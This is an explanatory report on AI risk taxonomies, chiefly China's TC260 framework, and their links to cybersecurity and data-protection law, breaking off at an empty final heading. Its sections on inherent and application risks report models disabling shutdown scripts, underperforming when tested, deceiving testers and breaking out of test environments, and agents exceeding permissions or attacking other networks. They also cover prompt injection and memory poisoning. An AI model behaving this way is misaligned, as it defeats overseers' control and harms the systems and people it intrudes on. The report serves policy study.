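# How governments classify AI risks, and how those classifications connect to cybersecurity and data-protection law

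## What is an AI risk taxonomy, and what did cybersecurity and data law already cover?

An AI risk taxonomy is an ordered list of the kinds of harm that artificial intelligence may cause, with rules for classifying each case. Governments write these taxonomies because a case's classification often determines which duties a company has, which regulator is in charge, and whether a product may be sold at all. China has its AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026. The European Union has its AI Act, and the United States has federal guidance and state laws. Rules on hacking, network security and personal information are older than all of these, and many AI incidents fall under those older rules first.

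### Risk, taxonomy and grading

Cybersecurity law defines "risk" more narrowly than everyday speech does. The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), which sets security duties for operators of important services, defines it as the potential for loss or disruption from an incident, expressed as a combination of the size of the loss and its likelihood. This definition works reasonably well for power cuts and ransomware, where past incidents can inform the estimate, but less well for some of the gravest harms feared from AI, because nobody can reliably estimate how likely they are.

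A taxonomy sorts AI risks by the kind of harm, such as a privacy breach or a biased decision, while risk grading ranks them by seriousness. China's framework began in 2024 as a classification. Version 2.0 refined the classes and introduced graded approaches to different levels of risk, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025).

In a risk taxonomy, the rules for classifying a case matter as much as the categories. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for chatbots and other generative AI services (GB/T 45654), lists 31 risks and sets tests for them. Before collecting training data from a source, a company must sample it, and it must not collect from the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a label that mainly covers 29 of the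 31 risks. At least 90 percent of the model's sampled outputs must be free of all 31. Sorting systems by level of risk can be harder. Al-Maamari (2025), in *Between Innovation and Oversight*, cites a study of more than 100 AI systems by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, which rated 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk but could not determine which level applied to the other 40 percent.

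AI risks are hard to classify partly because a single case can be sorted by several features. Suppose a hospital's website chatbot, which answers questions and books appointments, shows a visitor other patients' records.

A regulator who sorts by source classifies the same leak differently depending on where the fault began. The model may have memorised records from its training data, the hospital may have given the chatbot access to far too much of its database, or an outsider may have typed instructions that overrode the hospital's own.

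Sorting AI risks by use ignores their cause, so a chatbot that provides medical information is classified by that use alone. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, lists medical information services among the important settings that need protection matched to the level of risk.

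Classification by capability depends on the underlying model. Some laws apply only above a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A small model built to book appointments would fall below any such threshold, however many records it leaked. If the hospital instead rents a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time), the model may well exceed the threshold, but the resulting duties tend to fall on its developer, not the hospital.

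Finally, a taxonomy based on harm classifies this as a disclosure of personal information. The seriousness of the disclosure depends on how many patients it exposed and what their records contained.

### What cybersecurity law does

Cybersecurity law protects three properties of data and computer systems. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data, so the chatbot's leak violates it. Integrity means that nobody has wrongly altered the data or the system, for example by wrongly changing the blood type in a patient's file. Availability means that the system works when people need it, and it is lost when ransomware locks a ward out of its records. European law adds authenticity, the assurance that data come from their apparent source.

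These properties apply fairly easily to AI. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) include the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), its training data and the computers it runs on among the assets worth protecting. An attacker who steals the weights violates confidentiality, while one who adds corrupt examples to the training data, known as poisoning, violates integrity.

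The law's first protection is a set of duties on operators. The European Union's NIS 2 Directive applies mainly to medium-sized and larger organisations in listed sectors, including healthcare. They must take measures proportionate to their risks, and the required minimum includes risk analysis, backups, access control and supplier security. A hospital that rents its chatbot must therefore consider the vendor's weaknesses and development practices. The directive takes an "all-hazards approach" and defines an incident as any event that compromises the protected properties, so the chatbot's leak is an incident even if no one attacked the hospital.

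Other rules apply to products and their makers. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements, from design to production, for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software on the EU market. Most of its obligations start on 11 December 2027.

Operators and manufacturers both already have to report incidents. An operator under NIS 2 must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, stating whether it suspects a malicious act. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within a month after that. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the operator or considerable damage to other people. Manufacturers have had similar deadlines since 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting,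 they must report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, again within 24 and 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. If the chatbot counts as a product under the Act, the hospital and the chatbot's maker could each have to report the same leak.

Criminal law covers intruders. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), or Budapest Convention, requires its member countries to make it a crime to enter all or part of a computer system "without right". It groups this crime with interception, damage to data and interference with systems, as offences against confidentiality, integrity and availability. A second group covers forgery and fraud by computer. All of these offences require intention. A company can also be liable, but only if someone in a leading position commits the offence for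 the company's benefit, or if that person's lack of supervision lets someone under the company's authority do so. The convention does not provide for an intruder that is not a person.

Data-protection law protects the people whom the information describes. A hospital with flawless security can still violate it, for instance by training a chatbot on patients' letters without a legal ground. Cybersecurity law largely doesn't cover that case, because nothing has leaked. The Standardization Administration of China's standard requires a company to get people's consent before it trains on their personal information, and separate consent if the information is sensitive. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives people rights to see, correct and sometimes erase the information an organisation holds on them. NIS 2 leaves the GDPR unchanged, so organisations subject to both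 must meet both sets of duties.

### Target, tool or actor

AI can be the target, the tool or the actor in a security event. *Artificial intelligence and crime* (Hayward and Maas, 2021) introduced this split to criminologists as crimes against AI, crimes with AI and crimes by AI. AI is the target when an outsider feeds a hospital's chatbot crafted instructions until it reveals patient records. It is the tool when a fraudster has a language model write convincing emails to the hospital's staff. The third category can involve an AI agent, which is a system that plans and carries out tasks with software tools and limited human direction. An agent would be the actor if the hospital told it to clear a backlog of appointments and it got into a neighbouring clinic's database and took the data it needed, without anyone having hijacked it or told it to do so.

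Much official thinking treats AI only as something to protect or as a tool that people use. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile*, a draft from the US standards agency, has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, a set of conference slides by Gladyshev, fits AI crime into the existing headings of the Budapest Convention. It assumes that AI has no free will and that criminals can either attack it or misuse it.

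Maras (2026), in *AI crime*, written for the UN's crime research institute, covers the third position as crimes "by the machine", but in January 2026 she still described these as something to anticipate. (Her other headings do not match target and tool. "Crimes against the machine" covers both poisoning an AI's data and using AI to write malware.) By August, *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) could start from reported incidents in which agents had escaped their containment "unintentionally" and gained unauthorised access.

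Calling AI an actor does not make it a legal person. Under current law an AI system is property and cannot be a party to a lawsuit. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains this by comparing the system to an animal that injures someone, where the injured person sues the owner or keeper. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that the owner or keeper's share of the blame is hard to determine, since the legal system was built for human operators and an agent can even hire people to do parts of a job. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* argues that responsibility could extend to the agents themselves where tracing it to a person is impractical. For now, "actor" means only that no person chose the harmful step. An agent that breaks into a system on its user's orders is a tool, while one that does so because an outsider slipped it false instructions is first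 a target and then a tool.

### Why "safety" and "security" blur

Engineers distinguish safety, which concerns unintended harm, from security, which concerns deliberate attack. Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, the sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver recomputes it and compares the two. An attacker could alter the message and attach a new checksum to match, so guarding against attack requires a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a medical AI can be secure against data theft but unsafe because its advice is biased against some patients.

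In practice, a security failure can cause a safety failure, and vice versa. An attacker who hijacks a car can make it crash, and a model that accepts input without enough checking has a safety flaw that attackers can exploit. Official texts also don't follow the engineers' distinction between safety and security. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety matter. NIS 2 counts accidents as a security matter. In *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, a presentation from the European AI Office, Jugel treats security as part of safety, stating that a high-risk system that is not cybersecure is "by definition, not safe" under the Act.

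Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". GB/T 45654 uses "security" in its own English title. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology mostly chose "safety" because they judged that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate abuse.

In China, "safety" also covers political stability. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) notes that violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first among the standard's 31 risks, and warns Western researchers against assuming that China means the same thing by AI safety as they do. The warning is fair, but researchers who see common ground also have evidence. In a 2024 document, TC260 told companies to watch for AI that might deceive humans, copy and modify itself, or help with malware and biological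 or chemical weapons.

Two governments removed "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes in 2025, for different stated reasons. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* presented the new name as reflecting the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud, and child sexual abuse. That focus excluded bias and freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that the institute's work "won't change". He added in a statement on 24 February that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Lin and colleagues would classify risks from the models themselves as safety risks.

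The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and would also examine foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, read this as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. Lutnick's words support that reading, since he announced a break, whereas Kyle had promised continuity. Still, both institutes include cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons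 in their lists of risks.

### Statutes, standards, codes and guidance

Classifications of AI risk appear in documents of very different legal force.

| Instrument | What it is | Must a company follow it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | A law that a legislature has passed | Yes |
| Binding standard | Technical requirements that a law makes compulsory | Yes |
| Recommended standard | Technical requirements that no law directly imposes | No, though following them can help to prove compliance |
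| Code of practice | Methods or commitments, often drafted by regulators and companies together | No; companies choose to sign up |
| Guidance | An authority's explanation of how it reads the law | No, but inspectors are likely to read the law the same way |

The EU has two kinds of statute. A regulation, such as the Cyber Resilience Act, applies to companies directly, while a directive, such as NIS 2, requires each member state to write the rules into national law. European standards are voluntary, but a company that meets the named standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means it counts as meeting the matching legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. For general-purpose AI models, a code of practice spells out the AI Act's rules in detail, according to Jugel. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) describes the more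 than 80 pages of guidance that the European Commission published on the Cyber Resilience Act in July 2026. The guidance is not binding, but the authorities that police the market are expected to consult it.

China labels binding national standards GB and recommended ones GB/T. A standard's wording is a poor guide to whether it is binding. GB/T 45654, for example, is recommended, but it uses "shall" throughout in its instructions to companies. It grew out of TC260's 2024 document, a committee technical paper that ranked below a recommended standard. Even that paper included instructions for companies filing their AI services with the regulator to assess themselves against its requirements and submit the results.

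## How does China sort and grade AI risks?

China's main list of AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the committee behind the 2024 requirements for chatbots, released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI, guided the committee's work on it. No law requires companies to follow the framework.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks mainly by source and then calls for grading them by seriousness. The official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), summarizes the approach in three steps: classify the risks, counter them with technology, and govern them with wider policy.

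### Three classes of risk

TC260 sorts AI risks into three classes, based on three views of what AI is. As information technology, AI has inherent risks, which come from flaws in its models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. As a tool, it has application risks, because people can use it carelessly or maliciously. As an imitation and extension of human intelligence, it has derivative risks, because it can change society and might even escape human control.

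| Class | Group | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inherent | Models | Users strip the safety mechanisms from an open model |
| Inherent | Algorithms | Nobody can trace why a system made an error |
| Inherent | Data | An attacker corrupts the training data |
| Inherent | Computing infrastructure | A chip contains a backdoor |
| Application | AI agents | An agent has more permissions than its task requires |
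| Application | Embodied AI (robots and other machines) | A robot misreads its surroundings and injures someone |
| Application | Damage to cybersecurity | An unskilled attacker launches a complex attack |
| Derivative | Society, environment, culture and ethics | AI escapes human control |

The source of a risk helps show who should deal with it. Version 3.0 distinguishes model developers, service providers and users, and calls for clear safety responsibilities for each. In the hospital chatbot's leak, the developer has the most to fix if the model memorised the records, or the hospital if it gave the chatbot too much access.

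### Inherent risks, from hallucination to export controls

The inherent class has 17 entries. The model group begins with hallucination, where a model makes things up or contradicts the text it was given. Another entry covers unreliable safety mechanisms, with nearly opposite reasons listed for closed and open models. Only the maker of a closed model sets its safety rules, so outsiders can hardly audit them and users can't adjust them. With an open model, users can weaken or remove the safety mechanisms, and the maker can't repair every copy.

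The model group also covers unexpected behaviour. To finish a task, a model may break rules, take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. TC260 lists reported cases in which models rewrote or disabled their shutdown script, or deliberately did worse when they detected a test. The list also includes models that broke out of a test environment and into real external systems to improve their scores. This seems to describe the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. TC260 classes all of this, like hallucination, as a technical flaw in the model.

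The algorithm group is short and familiar: systems that nobody can explain, biased decisions, and performance that collapses when conditions change or someone interferes.

The data group is the longest, with seven entries, several of which overlap with older law. Data-protection law already applies when a company collects personal information improperly or a model gives out false information about a real person. TC260 extends poisoning beyond training data to anything a deployed system reads, including knowledge bases, web pages and an agent's memory. An entry on synthetic, or computer-generated, data has less precedent. A model that trains on too much synthetic data can drift away from the real world, lose rare information and amplify its own earlier errors. Synthetic data can also let someone work out the original data behind it.

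The fourth group, computing infrastructure, covers flaws and backdoors in chips, platforms that distribute computing work, and software components, including agent plug-ins. An attacker could exploit these to steal a model's weights or hijack its training.

The same group also includes the risk that supplies of chips, software, tools and services stop. According to this entry, certain countries use technological monopolies, export controls and other unilateral measures to obstruct development and maliciously cut the global AI supply chain. The entry names no country, though American controls on advanced chips are the obvious target.

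Listing export controls as a safety risk makes some sense, because cybersecurity law protects availability and a company that can't replace its chips may be unable to keep its service running. But the cause is another government's trade policy, which no test of a model or data centre would find. The entry also predates version 3.0, since Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a consultancy's summary of the first version, already includes supply chains among the risks.

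### Application risks: agents, robots and cyber-attacks

The application class starts with four entries on agents. A hospital's booking agent can illustrate each of them:

- **Identity and permissions.** The agent can open every patient's file although it only needs the calendar, or an attacker steals its login.
- **Planning.** The hospital tells it to shorten the waiting list, and it does so by cancelling appointments.
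- **Tools.** A plug-in that it relies on returns false data.
- **Memory.** An outsider plants a false instruction in its stored notes, and the agent follows it weeks later.

TC260 puts the risks of embodied AI in a separate category. Glare, a blocked view or deliberate interference can mislead a machine's sensors, and the machine can then injure people or damage property, for instance in a factory or an operating theatre. The category also covers machines that care for people or keep them company. Their harms include emotional dependence and manipulation, and it may be unclear who is responsible after an accident. The last entry covers groups of machines, such as warehouse robots, in which one failure can spread to the rest.

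Three more entries cover damage to cybersecurity. The first is the spread of the ability to carry out attacks. An attacker can now instruct AI in ordinary language to carry out a complex attack, and might even build autonomous cyberweapons and pass them on. Attacks become larger, more persistent and harder to detect.

The second is that defences lag behind attacks. Many security products compare activity with fixed rules or samples of known malware. AI can change an attack's tactics while it is under way, so TC260 sees a risk that such products will fail as a whole. AI has also developed unevenly, which upsets the balance of security between those who have it and those who don't.

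The remaining entry covers cases where an agent given a legitimate task breaks the rules, then plans and carries out an attack on its own. In severe cases, this could cause widespread incidents without warning. A second box cites research and tests in which advanced models completed simulated multi-step attacks, broke the limits of their test environments and connected to outside networks.

This entry gives AI as an actor its own official category, which the Budapest Convention lacks. The agent that took data from a neighbouring clinic would fit the category exactly, but the entry doesn't establish who is responsible for the break-in.

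### Derivative risks and loss of control

Derivative risks are risks to society as a whole. Version 3.0 names effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, that the previous version, 2.0, covered falling demand for traditional labour, the erosion of people's capacity to learn and create independently, and emotional dependence on humanlike AI. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, also lists pressure on energy and other resources.

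Loss of control also belongs to this class. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI. It separates two meanings. In the first, a system fails to run according to its rules or people's wishes. In the second, people lose the ability to steer and manage it. A car with a stuck accelerator is out of control in the first sense even if the driver can still switch off the engine.

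The glossary's distinction helps explain why similar events appear in all three of TC260's classes. A model that disables its shutdown script has departed from its rules, which is an inherent risk. An agent attacking another company's network to finish a task is an application risk, and if people can no longer stop the agent, the situation is also a derivative risk. A single agent could do all of this, and its operator would have reason to consult the countermeasures for all three classes.

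It is harder to judge how seriously Chinese policymakers take loss of control. The preface to 3.0 mentions early signs that AI can improve itself, and raises the possibility that its speed and direction will exceed human prediction and control. One of the five governing principles is to keep AI under human control at all times. But the newsletter AI Safety in China describes a report from a major state-affiliated think tank that accepted the risk and ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. These positions are compatible, since people who think AI is governable can still want an off switch, and may want one partly because they think AI can be governed.

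### How the framework changed from 2024 to 2026

TC260 published version 1.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024. SESEC and the law scholar Wen Yuheng, whom state television interviewed about the framework, say it had two classes of risk, inherent and application. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts three, including derivative risks. The disagreement is probably about headings. Sheehan and Singer quote a passage from version 1.0 on how AI changes views of employment, fertility and education, so that version covered some derivative risks before TC260 made them a separate class.

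Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. It covered nearly thirty risks and made derivative risks a separate class. Sheehan and Singer single out its treatment of open models, whose weights anyone can download. This was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks these models pose. A flaw in an open model can spread to anything built on it, and criminals can more easily train malicious versions. Chinese companies release many of the leading open models, and the government has generally supported them.

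The 2025 version also expanded the coverage of weapons to include loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, which extremists might obtain through an AI system that looks up information for them. According to Geopolitechs, version 1.0 had already mentioned such knowledge. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates. Version 2.0 also introduced a way to grade risks, while 1.0 had only the idea of grading systems.

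The main change in 3.0 is its attention to agents. Wen said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that this was because models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and what agents do in virtual space now affects the real world. Besides the entries on agents and robots, 3.0 has a separate appendix on managing agent risks. *AI治理正从回答转向执行* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), notes that the framework covers agents from design and deployment, through instructions, planning, tools, memory and output, to retirement.

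A few months earlier, on 8 May 2026, the CAC and two other government bodies issued joint opinions on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes this as the first time China systematically treated agents as a subject of governance in their own right, rather than as another use of language models. 虎嗅网 reports that the opinions prohibit agents from doing anything their users have not authorised. TC260's permissions entry describes the same problem as a risk.

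### Matching risks to countermeasures

Version 3.0 has a chapter of technical countermeasures, with one part for each class of risk. Version 2.0 was already built around matching countermeasures to risks. For example, it proposed that developers exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from a model's training to counter the spread of weapons knowledge. To guard against loss of control, it also proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control", which would let people stop a system in extreme situations.

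Other risks were paired with weak countermeasures. For flaws that spread from open models, the countermeasure was to strengthen the assessment of such flaws. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying. That seems right, because an assessment may find a flaw without repairing the copies people have already downloaded. Version 3.0 goes further and prohibits certain acts in downloading and using open models, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a fuller text of Wen's interview.

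For agents, 虎嗅网 argues that training a model to behave well is only a soft limit. An attacker can still slip it false instructions or corrupt its memory. Hard limits have to sit outside the model, in a layer that checks each action before it happens. The commentary gives some possible rules:

- A payment above 50,000 yuan goes to a person for approval.
- A deletion of more than 100 files waits five minutes while the system alerts an administrator.
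- An agent that passes work to another agent cannot pass on more authority than it has.

These examples are the commentator's and are not TC260 requirements. Companies already sell products of this type, such as an Alibaba Cloud gateway that intercepts an agent's requests to outside tools and checks them against a policy.

Version 3.0 also has a chapter on wider policy, which includes regulatory sandboxes where companies can try out new technology under supervision. Another chapter gives guidance for four stages: developing a model, building and deploying an application, running it, and using it. Version 2.0 introduced this division into stages, with more than 30 measures. For a hospital chatbot, the developer would be able to return to an earlier version if a new one causes problems. The hospital would check outside tools for vulnerabilities before launch and keep logs once the chatbot is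 running, and patients would learn not to type in sensitive details.

Many of these measures depend on tests that are still immature. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the national radio broadcaster's website, the CAC official Wang Zhiwei said China still lacked regular professional testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. He also wanted better tools for risks that cross into data security and personal information. Li Yangchun, from one of the institutes that drafted 3.0, described a three-layer system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators make spot checks.

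### Grading by scenario, intelligence and scale

Grading separates applications that a list of risks would treat much alike, such as a chatbot that recommends films and one that recommends medicines, both of which can hallucinate. Version 3.0 grades applications by three factors: the scenario in which people use them, their level of intelligence, and the scale of their use. For a hospital chatbot, the scenario might be giving out visiting hours or advising on doses. Its level of intelligence, in this sense, is higher if it changes a prescription by itself than if it drafts a suggestion for a doctor. Its scale is larger if it serves a whole province than if it is being tried on one ward.

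Version 2.0 pairs these factors with five risk levels, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Wen describes the purpose as a moving balance, with safeguards tightening when the risk is high and relaxing when it is low.

General factors leave a lot of room for argument, so TC260 began work on a formal standard. Ten days after it released 2.0, it invited organisations to help write one, and on 15 July 2026 it published a draft for comment. China Briefing, a business publication, explains the method. A company first classifies its application along three dimensions:

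- the scenario, such as finance, healthcare or education;
- the task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously;
- the application's capability and autonomy.

The company then grades the application by how likely each risk is and how severe its effects would be. The five levels are low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major, which look like different English translations of the levels in 2.0. An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition together with derivative risks, and ethics. Under the "highest and strictest" principle, the worst result sets the overall level.

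The draft's dimensions are similar to the framework's factors, but the type of task replaces scale. Scale presumably still affects severity, because the same error does more damage when it reaches a million people. The five domains are similar to those in Version 1.0, from 2024, which sorted applications into network, real-world, cognitive and ethical domains. The draft adds one for information.

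China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027 and describes the 14-month window as unusually long. The year is probably a mistake for 2026, because 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the draft's release, and 60 days is a common comment period for Chinese national standards. If so, the consultation closed the day before TC260 released version 3.0.

### A hospital assistant under the draft standard

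Suppose a group of forty hospitals runs an AI assistant that answers patients' questions and reschedules appointments without asking staff. The scenario is healthcare, and the task is partly content generation and partly autonomous control. The assistant's capability is that of an agent, since it plans several steps and uses the hospitals' booking software.

The company next works through the five domains. The table uses invented grades to show the method.

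| Domain | What could go wrong | Likelihood | Severity | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber systems | An attacker takes over the assistant's access to the booking software | Medium | High | 3, relatively serious |
| Information | A patient sees someone else's records | Medium | High | 3, relatively serious |
| Physical world | The assistant postpones an urgent appointment and the patient dies | Low | Very high | 4, major |
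| Cognition and derivative risks | Patients rely on its advice and stop seeing doctors | Medium | Moderate | 2, general |
| Ethics | Some groups of patients get later appointments | Medium | Moderate | 2, general |

These grades average 2.8, which would round to relatively serious. Under the strictest-level principle, the grade in one domain makes the whole application major, so a company cannot offset a deadly risk with good scores elsewhere.

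It also affects design. If staff had to approve every change to an urgent appointment, the physical risk might fall to level 2. The overall grade would then drop only to 3, because the cyber and information risks would still be at that level. To reach level 2, the hospitals would have to reduce both as well, for example by cutting the assistant off from patient records. China Briefing advises companies to design for a target level from the start, because changing a live product to lower its grade costs much more.

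Likelihood is the weak point, because it is hardest to estimate for the most serious harms. A low estimate can reduce the grade of a catastrophic risk, much as the think tank ranked loss of control below other priorities. The strictest-level principle doesn't correct this, because it only selects the highest grade that assessors have already assigned.

A grade can also go out of date quickly. 虎嗅网 describes an agent that can only read email in the morning, gains a tool for sending it in the afternoon, connects to a company database the next day and has access to payments a week later. By then, the product has the same name but completely different risks. China Briefing expects the draft's dynamic reassessment to make classification ongoing. Even frequent reassessment may be too slow for an agent that can install its own tools, so 虎嗅网 wants a check on every action as well as a grade for the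 product.

China already has other grading schemes. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, the May opinions on agents impose duties by sector. Healthcare and public safety count as high-risk and will face mandatory standards, filing with the government and product recalls, while low-risk sectors regulate themselves. The hospital assistant would count as high-risk whatever its score in the table.

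An industry guide from June 2026 could cause more confusion, because 5 is the best grade on its scale but the worst in TC260's draft. 曹 and 向 (2026), in *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布*, report that the state news site Xinhuanet and a government research institute led work on the scale, which grades assistant agents by how well they are protected. An L1 assistant has basic safeguards, and an L5 assistant can withstand advanced, persistent attackers. Buyers can still use the two scales together. An expert who helped write the guide said that buyers should match an assistant's level to the risk of the setting, so a hospital whose application is graded as major under TC260's method would look for an assistant near the top of the industry scale.

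### Diplomacy or a domestic roadmap?

Analysts disagree about whether TC260's framework is mainly diplomacy or mainly a plan for Chinese regulators and companies. If it is mainly diplomacy, its passages on catastrophe and human control show how China wants to appear to other governments. Those passages are better evidence of what officials worry about, and of what rules may come next, if the framework is mainly a domestic plan.

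The document's stated purpose supports reading it as diplomacy. Version 2.0 said that its predecessor was meant to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a 2023 proposal to other countries, and to build consensus among governments. The announcement of 3.0 mentions the initiative again. All three versions have an official English text. Version 3.0 calls for a global governance framework and names the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China has promoted, as a platform for it. Li Yangchun spoke of helping countries in the Global South build AI capacity. The export-control entry also fits this reading because it puts a complaint about foreign trade policy into a document that foreign officials will read.

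Sheehan and Singer nonetheless conclude that version 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience. Much of their evidence is what followed each release. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan for technical standards to put it into practice, and standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force by the time Sheehan and Singer wrote. They also note that TC260 released version 2.0 during Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, although the United Nations General Assembly met the following week. China used the UN meetings to present a different initiative, on spreading AI through the economy.

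Events since then support them. Version 3.0 also came out during Cybersecurity Week. By then, TC260 had turned version 2.0's grading principles into a draft national standard. In July 2026, the committee sought participants to write separate documents for finance, healthcare and broadcasting. China dropped a general AI law from its legislative plans for 2025, which leaves standards to set many of the rules that a statute might have set. Geopolitechs thinks the CAC keeps its influence at home through the yearly updates, while the new international organisation represents China abroad.

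The domestic reading is more convincing for some parts of the framework than for others. Sheehan and Singer note that China's binding AI rules have so far been driven mainly by control of political content, and less by concerns about privacy, discrimination and jobs. Entries on illegal content therefore have a clear path into law. Entries on weapons knowledge and loss of control have less precedent, although TC260 did tell companies in 2024 to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves. The sector documents for finance, healthcare and broadcasting will be an early test, because they could either turn the entries on agents into specific requirements or leave them out.

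## How does China's framework connect to its Cybersecurity Law?

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, sets security duties for everyone who runs a network, which in practice includes almost every company with an online AI service. Regulators cannot fine a company for ignoring TC260's framework, but many of the risks it lists also appear in technical standards and in a 2023 regulation on generative AI that relies on the Cybersecurity Law for its penalties. The law did not address AI until an amendment took effect on 1 January 2026.

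### Article 20

The amendment's new Article 20 commits the state to support research on AI theory and algorithms and to build up training data and computing power. The state will also improve ethical rules for AI, strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight, and encourage the use of AI in cyber defence. *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026), Laney Zhang's summary for the Library of Congress, covers the support for development but leaves out ethics and oversight. Most of Article 20 is about development, but the part relevant to TC260's work is the wording on oversight.

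Article 20 doesn't require companies to test models, grade applications, file services or do anything else, so they can't breach it. It also leaves open which risks the state will monitor, who will assess them and by what standard. Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog on data regulation, notes that the article has no mechanism for carrying it out, and expects more specific regulations or technical standards to follow.

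Zhang Yanlai, a lawyer cited in Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025), sees the law's new AI clause as a legal foundation for future AI safety rules. Ministries can now cite a national statute that names AI when they write such rules. It is less clear how much they needed one, since the CAC and six other bodies had already regulated generative AI in 2023 under the older cybersecurity and data laws.

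### Higher fines and longer reach

The amendment's penalties affect companies more directly. They depend partly on whether a company runs critical information infrastructure, meaning systems such as power grids and payment networks whose failure could seriously harm the country. The Library of Congress gives the old and new maximum fines for failing to meet security duties:

| Who fails to protect a network | Old maximum | New maximum | When the new maximum applies |
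| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network operator | 100,000 yuan | 2 million yuan (about $286,000) | Grave consequences, such as a large-scale data leak |
| Operator of critical infrastructure | 1 million yuan | 10 million yuan (about $1.43 million) | Especially grave consequences, such as the loss of the infrastructure's main functions |

Individuals can also be fined up to 1 million yuan in the most serious cases, according to Inside Privacy. For a large AI company, 2 million yuan is still a small sum. A leak of personal information can lead to much larger fines under the Personal Information Protection Law, up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover.

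The law also covers more activity abroad than it used to. Previously, it covered foreign attacks and other harmful activities only if they targeted critical infrastructure in China and had grave consequences. Article 77 now makes people and organisations overseas legally responsible for any activity that endangers China's cybersecurity. Someone abroad who planted corrupt data in a Chinese chatbot could be liable even if the chatbot had nothing to do with critical infrastructure. The authorities can still impose sanctions such as freezing assets only if the consequences are grave.

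### Older grades for networks and data

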